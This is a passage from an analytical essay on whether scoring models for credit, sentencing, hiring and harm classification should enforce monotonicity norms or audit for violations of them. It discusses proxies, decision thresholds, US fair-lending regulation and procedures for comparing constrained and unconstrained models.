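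Violations can also give rejected applicants grounds to contest a decision. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) proposes a way to find changes to an application that would have reversed the decision. If an applicant learns that more late payments would have helped, they have direct evidence that the classifier violated the norm.

Auditing also leaves a disputed norm open to revision. A court that comes to doubt whether repeat offenders deserve longer sentences can examine where and how often an unconstrained model departed from that norm. If the model had been constrained to follow the norm, there would be no departures to examine.

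Supporters of enforcement can reply that a developer may train an unconstrained model for diagnosis and still deploy the constrained one, which answers the worry about hidden clues, at least where the developer can afford to train both. They can add that an audit protects nobody until somebody acts on it, and a company that finds 200 violations a week before launch will be tempted to call them minor. Supporters of auditing can reply that a guarantee for every input includes the inputs for which the norm is wrong, and that diagnosis doesn't help the people affected if the constrained model still decides their cases.

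### Proxies, ignored inputs and missing values

Even a correct norm protects less than it seems to. Let z be the constrained input and w a free input that tends to change with it. When z rises by one unit, the average score changes by about

∂f/∂z + ∂f/∂w × dw/dz.

The constraint controls only the first term. Suppose a lender gives applicants aged 62 or over 5 extra points, and gives everyone 3 points for each online purchase in a month. If 35-year-olds average 12 purchases and 70-year-olds average 4, the older group gets 5 more points for age but 24 fewer for purchases than the younger group. A test that changes only age shows a gain of 5, so the model passes.

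If people who shop online more repay no more reliably than others of the same age, online purchases are only a proxy for age and the lender should remove them as an input. If those people do repay more reliably, the input carries information beyond age.

A score that ignores the constrained input, as the lattice did with LSAT scores, passes too. To detect this, the developer should report the average effect of moving the input through its whole range,

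R = average of f(x, z_max) − f(x, z_min),

over the cases in the test set. A value near zero has several possible explanations, and one of them is that the constraint has the wrong direction. If the true curve falls and the constraint forbids falling, a flat curve is often the best the model can do. Comparing R with the same figure for an unconstrained model will usually expose this.

A developer can also demand a minimum effect,

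f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z) + m × d,

by adding m × z to a monotonic score. But somebody then has to justify m, which is a stronger moral claim than a direction. For harm that a driver caused by bad luck, many philosophers would insist that m is zero.

Missing values are easy to overlook. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the home-equity model, lists separate points for applicants without an outside estimate, and two of the three codes for a missing value get 0. An applicant with an estimate of 60 would therefore lose 1.799 risk points if either of those codes replaced the estimate. The constraint orders the known values but doesn't cover missing ones. In a blame score, a similar gap could lower the score of a defendant whose victim's medical report never reached the file.

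### How sure does the developer have to be?

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. It concerns only cases in which the constraint changes a decision. Let p be the probability that the norm holds in such a case. B is the harm of a wrongful reversal, in which the model breaks a norm that holds. D is the harm of a wrongly forced order, in which the constraint imposes a norm that doesn't hold. Without the constraint, the expected harm is pB. With it, the expected harm is (1 − p)D. Enforcement is therefore better if

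pB > (1 − p)D, or p > D/(B + D).

With B = 1 and D = 3, the threshold is 3/4:

| Probability that the norm holds | Expected harm without the constraint | Expected harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

A developer who is 95% sure of a norm in general shouldn't simply enter 0.95. The rule applies where the unconstrained model disagrees with the norm, and that disagreement is itself evidence. Suppose an unconstrained model reverses the order in 60% of the places where the norm fails. How often it does so where the norm holds depends on the data, and Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability:

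| Data around the case | Reversals where the norm holds | Updated probability that the norm holds |
|---|---|---|
| Few and noisy | 30% | 90% |
| Moderate | 10% | 76% |
| Plentiful and clean | 2% | 39% |

A reversal is therefore a reason to enforce the norm where data are sparse, but a reason to doubt the norm if it appears among thousands of cleanly labeled cases. The labels matter because biased recruiters produce reversals however many résumés they score, so a large data set with suspect labels belongs nearer the first row than the last.

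Most constraints apply to every case, including exceptions to the norm, where enforcing it can do a lot of harm. Suppose a constraint changes 100 decisions, and the norm has a 90% chance of holding in 90 of them but only a 10% chance in the other ten. With the same B and D, the expected harm is 82 without the constraint and 54 with it. Enforcing the norm only for the 90 reduces the harm to 28, so it is worth looking for whatever distinguishes the ten.

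Human review can do better than either option. If a reviewer always judges correctly and each review counts as a loss of 0.2 on the same scale, review is the best choice when p is between 0.20 and 0.93. Reviewers make mistakes, so the real range is narrower. Still, with harms like these, a constraint mainly makes sense for decisions too numerous or too quick for people to check.

The rule also assumes that one kind of harm can compensate for the other. Wang and Gupta call their constraints deontological, meaning that they govern how a model may treat a person, whatever the total consequences. People who see a norm this way would enforce it below the threshold as well, and a lender must do the same if the norm is a legal requirement.

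### What lenders do

American lenders must follow one such norm. Under the CFPB's Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a scoring system may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method. In a model without separate points for age, the lender could score each applicant aged 62 or over at their own age and at every age from 18 to 61, then keep the most favourable result. Loan officers who decide by judgement face a stricter rule. They may use age only to assess something else relevant to creditworthiness, such as how long an applicant's income will last.

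The rule allows some reversals in the sense used here. Some lenders use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone older. The CFPB doesn't regard this as scoring age, because elderly applicants share a scorecard with a wide range of other people. However, a 70-year-old might still have scored higher on the scorecard for younger applicants.

Regulation B changed in 2026, though the age rule stayed. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments took effect on 21 July and removed the "effects test", under which a policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. A neutral criterion now counts as discrimination only if somebody designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people with a protected characteristic. In the formula for proxies, Regulation B still controls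 the direct effect of an elderly applicant's age, but it now controls the indirect effect only if it is intended. The lender in the example could keep its points for online purchases unless it chose them with that intent.

This part of the law may change again. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued on 29 October 2026 over the effects test and two other amendments, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second lawsuit against the new rule, according to the legal news service Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The other two amendments concern credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and discouraging people from applying, so the plaintiffs aren't challenging the age rule.

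Lenders constrain many more inputs than the law mentions. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 home-equity applications for a public competition and asked for models that respected certain directions. AI Explainability 360 reproduces the list:

| Required direction as the input rises | Inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk never rises | 12 | Months since the last late payment |
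| Risk never falls | 6 | Credit enquiries in the last six months |
| None | 5 | Total number of accounts |

Two of the twelve constraints seem to be mistakes. They require that the predicted risk never rise with the counts of accounts on which an applicant was ever at least 60 or 90 days late. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022), which uses the same data, constrains both counts in the opposite direction. A developer following the original list could build a model that provably never penalizes serious late payments, and a verifier would certify it. Accuracy might not reveal the problem, because the model could rely on other inputs, such as the share of accounts never paid late.

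Lenders can also enforce a norm by deleting data. Chen and Zhang mention that late payments can disappear from a person's credit record after about seven years. Once an old lapse is gone from the data, a model can't give it more weight than a recent one.

The claim by Chen, Lin and colleagues that monotonicity is essential to the legal requirements for lending models seems too strong for American law in general. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) to replace the 2011 guidance. Its principles for developing and validating models contain no monotonicity requirement, and a bank that departs from the guidance won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. The commercial reasons for enforcing monotonicity are probably stronger. FICO's *Trusted AI* recommends monotonic neural networks because they make a score's movements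 palatable in regulated fields, and *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) argues that companies are unlikely to accept even a very accurate credit model that doesn't meet regulatory requirements.

The new guidance describes work that suits both enforcing and auditing the norm. Banks should examine the assumptions and judgements behind a model's design, and they may compare it with other models. Where a design relies heavily on expert judgement, as a list of directions does, comparing predictions with outcomes helps to test that judgement. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a classifier that uses a language model to read loan applications. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, also withdrew examination guidance on credit scoring from 1997 and announced plans to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

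### Training both versions

A developer can test what a monotonicity constraint does before deciding whether to enforce the norm or audit for it. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) compares XGBoost models trained on Lending Club data with and without monotonicity constraints. The two models relied on similar inputs, but the constraints pushed individual estimates of default risk towards the mean. They lowered the estimates more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid, which explains why the constrained model performed worse.

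Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints shouldn't in principle harm people's access to credit. Averages can't show whether that's true, because a safe borrower whose estimated risk rises towards the mean may still lose a loan or pay more for it. Someone has to check the individual decisions that change.

The developer can first write down the norm, the purpose of the score and any known exceptions, so that the results don't influence them. The developer can then train several versions with the constraint and several without it, on the same data but from different random starting points. Unconstrained versions will also disagree with each other, so if two of them differ on 200 of 10,000 applicants, and a constrained and an unconstrained version differ on 210, the constraint has probably changed very little.

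For each changed decision, the developer then varies the constrained input and looks for a value at which the unconstrained model breaks the norm. Sometimes no such value exists, because retraining also changes how the model weights its other inputs. The list should also include artificial pairs from regions with few real applicants.

Judges then see the two cases in each pair side by side, in random order and without scores. They say which should score higher or whether the two should tie, and what else they would need to know. The judges shouldn't be the people who labelled the training data, since they would probably repeat any bias in their labels. The Federal Reserve's guidance similarly calls for "effective challenge" by critics with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

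| What the judges find | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| The norm is right and similar cases are rare | Enforce it |
| The labels are biased | Collect new labels, then enforce it |
| The answer depends on a fact the model doesn't receive | Add the input and compare the versions again |
| The "wrong" order is right in an identifiable context | Make the direction depend on the context |
| The judges disagree about the norm itself | Leave it out and report the violations |

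The share of pairs in which the judges support the norm is also an estimate of p, but showing that p is above the 75% threshold can take hundreds of pairs. If the judges support the norm in 80 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%, which includes the threshold. With 320 of 400, it runs from 76% to 84%, which is above the threshold.

A developer who enforces the norm can keep retraining an unconstrained version of the model on new data without using it to make decisions. If the unconstrained version starts to break the norm where it previously did not, the labels or the applicants may have changed, and the constrained model would not show that change.

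### Four norms

Speeding fines are an easy case for enforcement. The norm is that driving further over the limit never lowers the fine. Even if a wrongly forced order were ten times as harmful as a wrongful reversal, the threshold for enforcing the norm would be 10/11, or 91%, and it is hard to think of a driver who should pay less for having driven faster. The speed limit and type of road have to be separate inputs, because 25 km/h over on an empty motorway may deserve a smaller fine than 20 km/h over outside a school. Emergencies, such as taking an injured passenger to hospital, also need a separate input. A published table of fines in ascending order is probably better than any trained model, since drivers can check it themselves.

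For job experience, the developer should audit first. Recruiters' scores may contain age discrimination, and enforcing the norm immediately would hide it and lower the scores of mid-career applicants. The developer should have new recruiters score the résumés without dates or other signs of age, and then add the constraint to deal with the remaining noise. The developer must also remove graduation year from the inputs. If it remains unconstrained, the model can penalize early graduation and reproduce almost the entire age penalty, even though its curve for experience never falls. This assumes that the score measures merit. A model that predicts how long somebody will stay in a junior job does not need the constraint, because very experienced people may well leave sooner.

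In sentencing, whether to enforce a norm about youth depends on what the score measures. If it measures blame, the developer can enforce the norm that youth never raises the score, because people who disagree about how much youth matters mostly agree on the direction of its effect. A score that measures risk, or combines risk with blame, shouldn't have this constraint. The developer should also check the blame score for proxies. Many 18-year-olds have no steady job, so a model that treats unemployment as aggravating could penalize youth without using age.

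In a text-based harm classifier, the developer can enforce the norm for severity in the final scoring layer, but the extractor limits what that achieves. Suppose the norm holds in 98% of cases, and the extractor puts two texts that are one severity level apart in the right order 84% of the time. The forced order is right if both are right or both are wrong:

0.98 × 0.84 + 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.83.

That is enough when D is three times B. When D is five times B, the threshold is 0.83, and the probability, 0.826 before rounding, falls just short. For texts two levels apart, which the extractor orders correctly 98% of the time, the probability rises to 0.96. Counting an unconstrained layer's disagreement as evidence against the norm would lower these probabilities. The constraint still has little downside and is probably worth having in the final layer, but the decision to release the classifier should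 depend on an audit of the whole system with pairs of texts.
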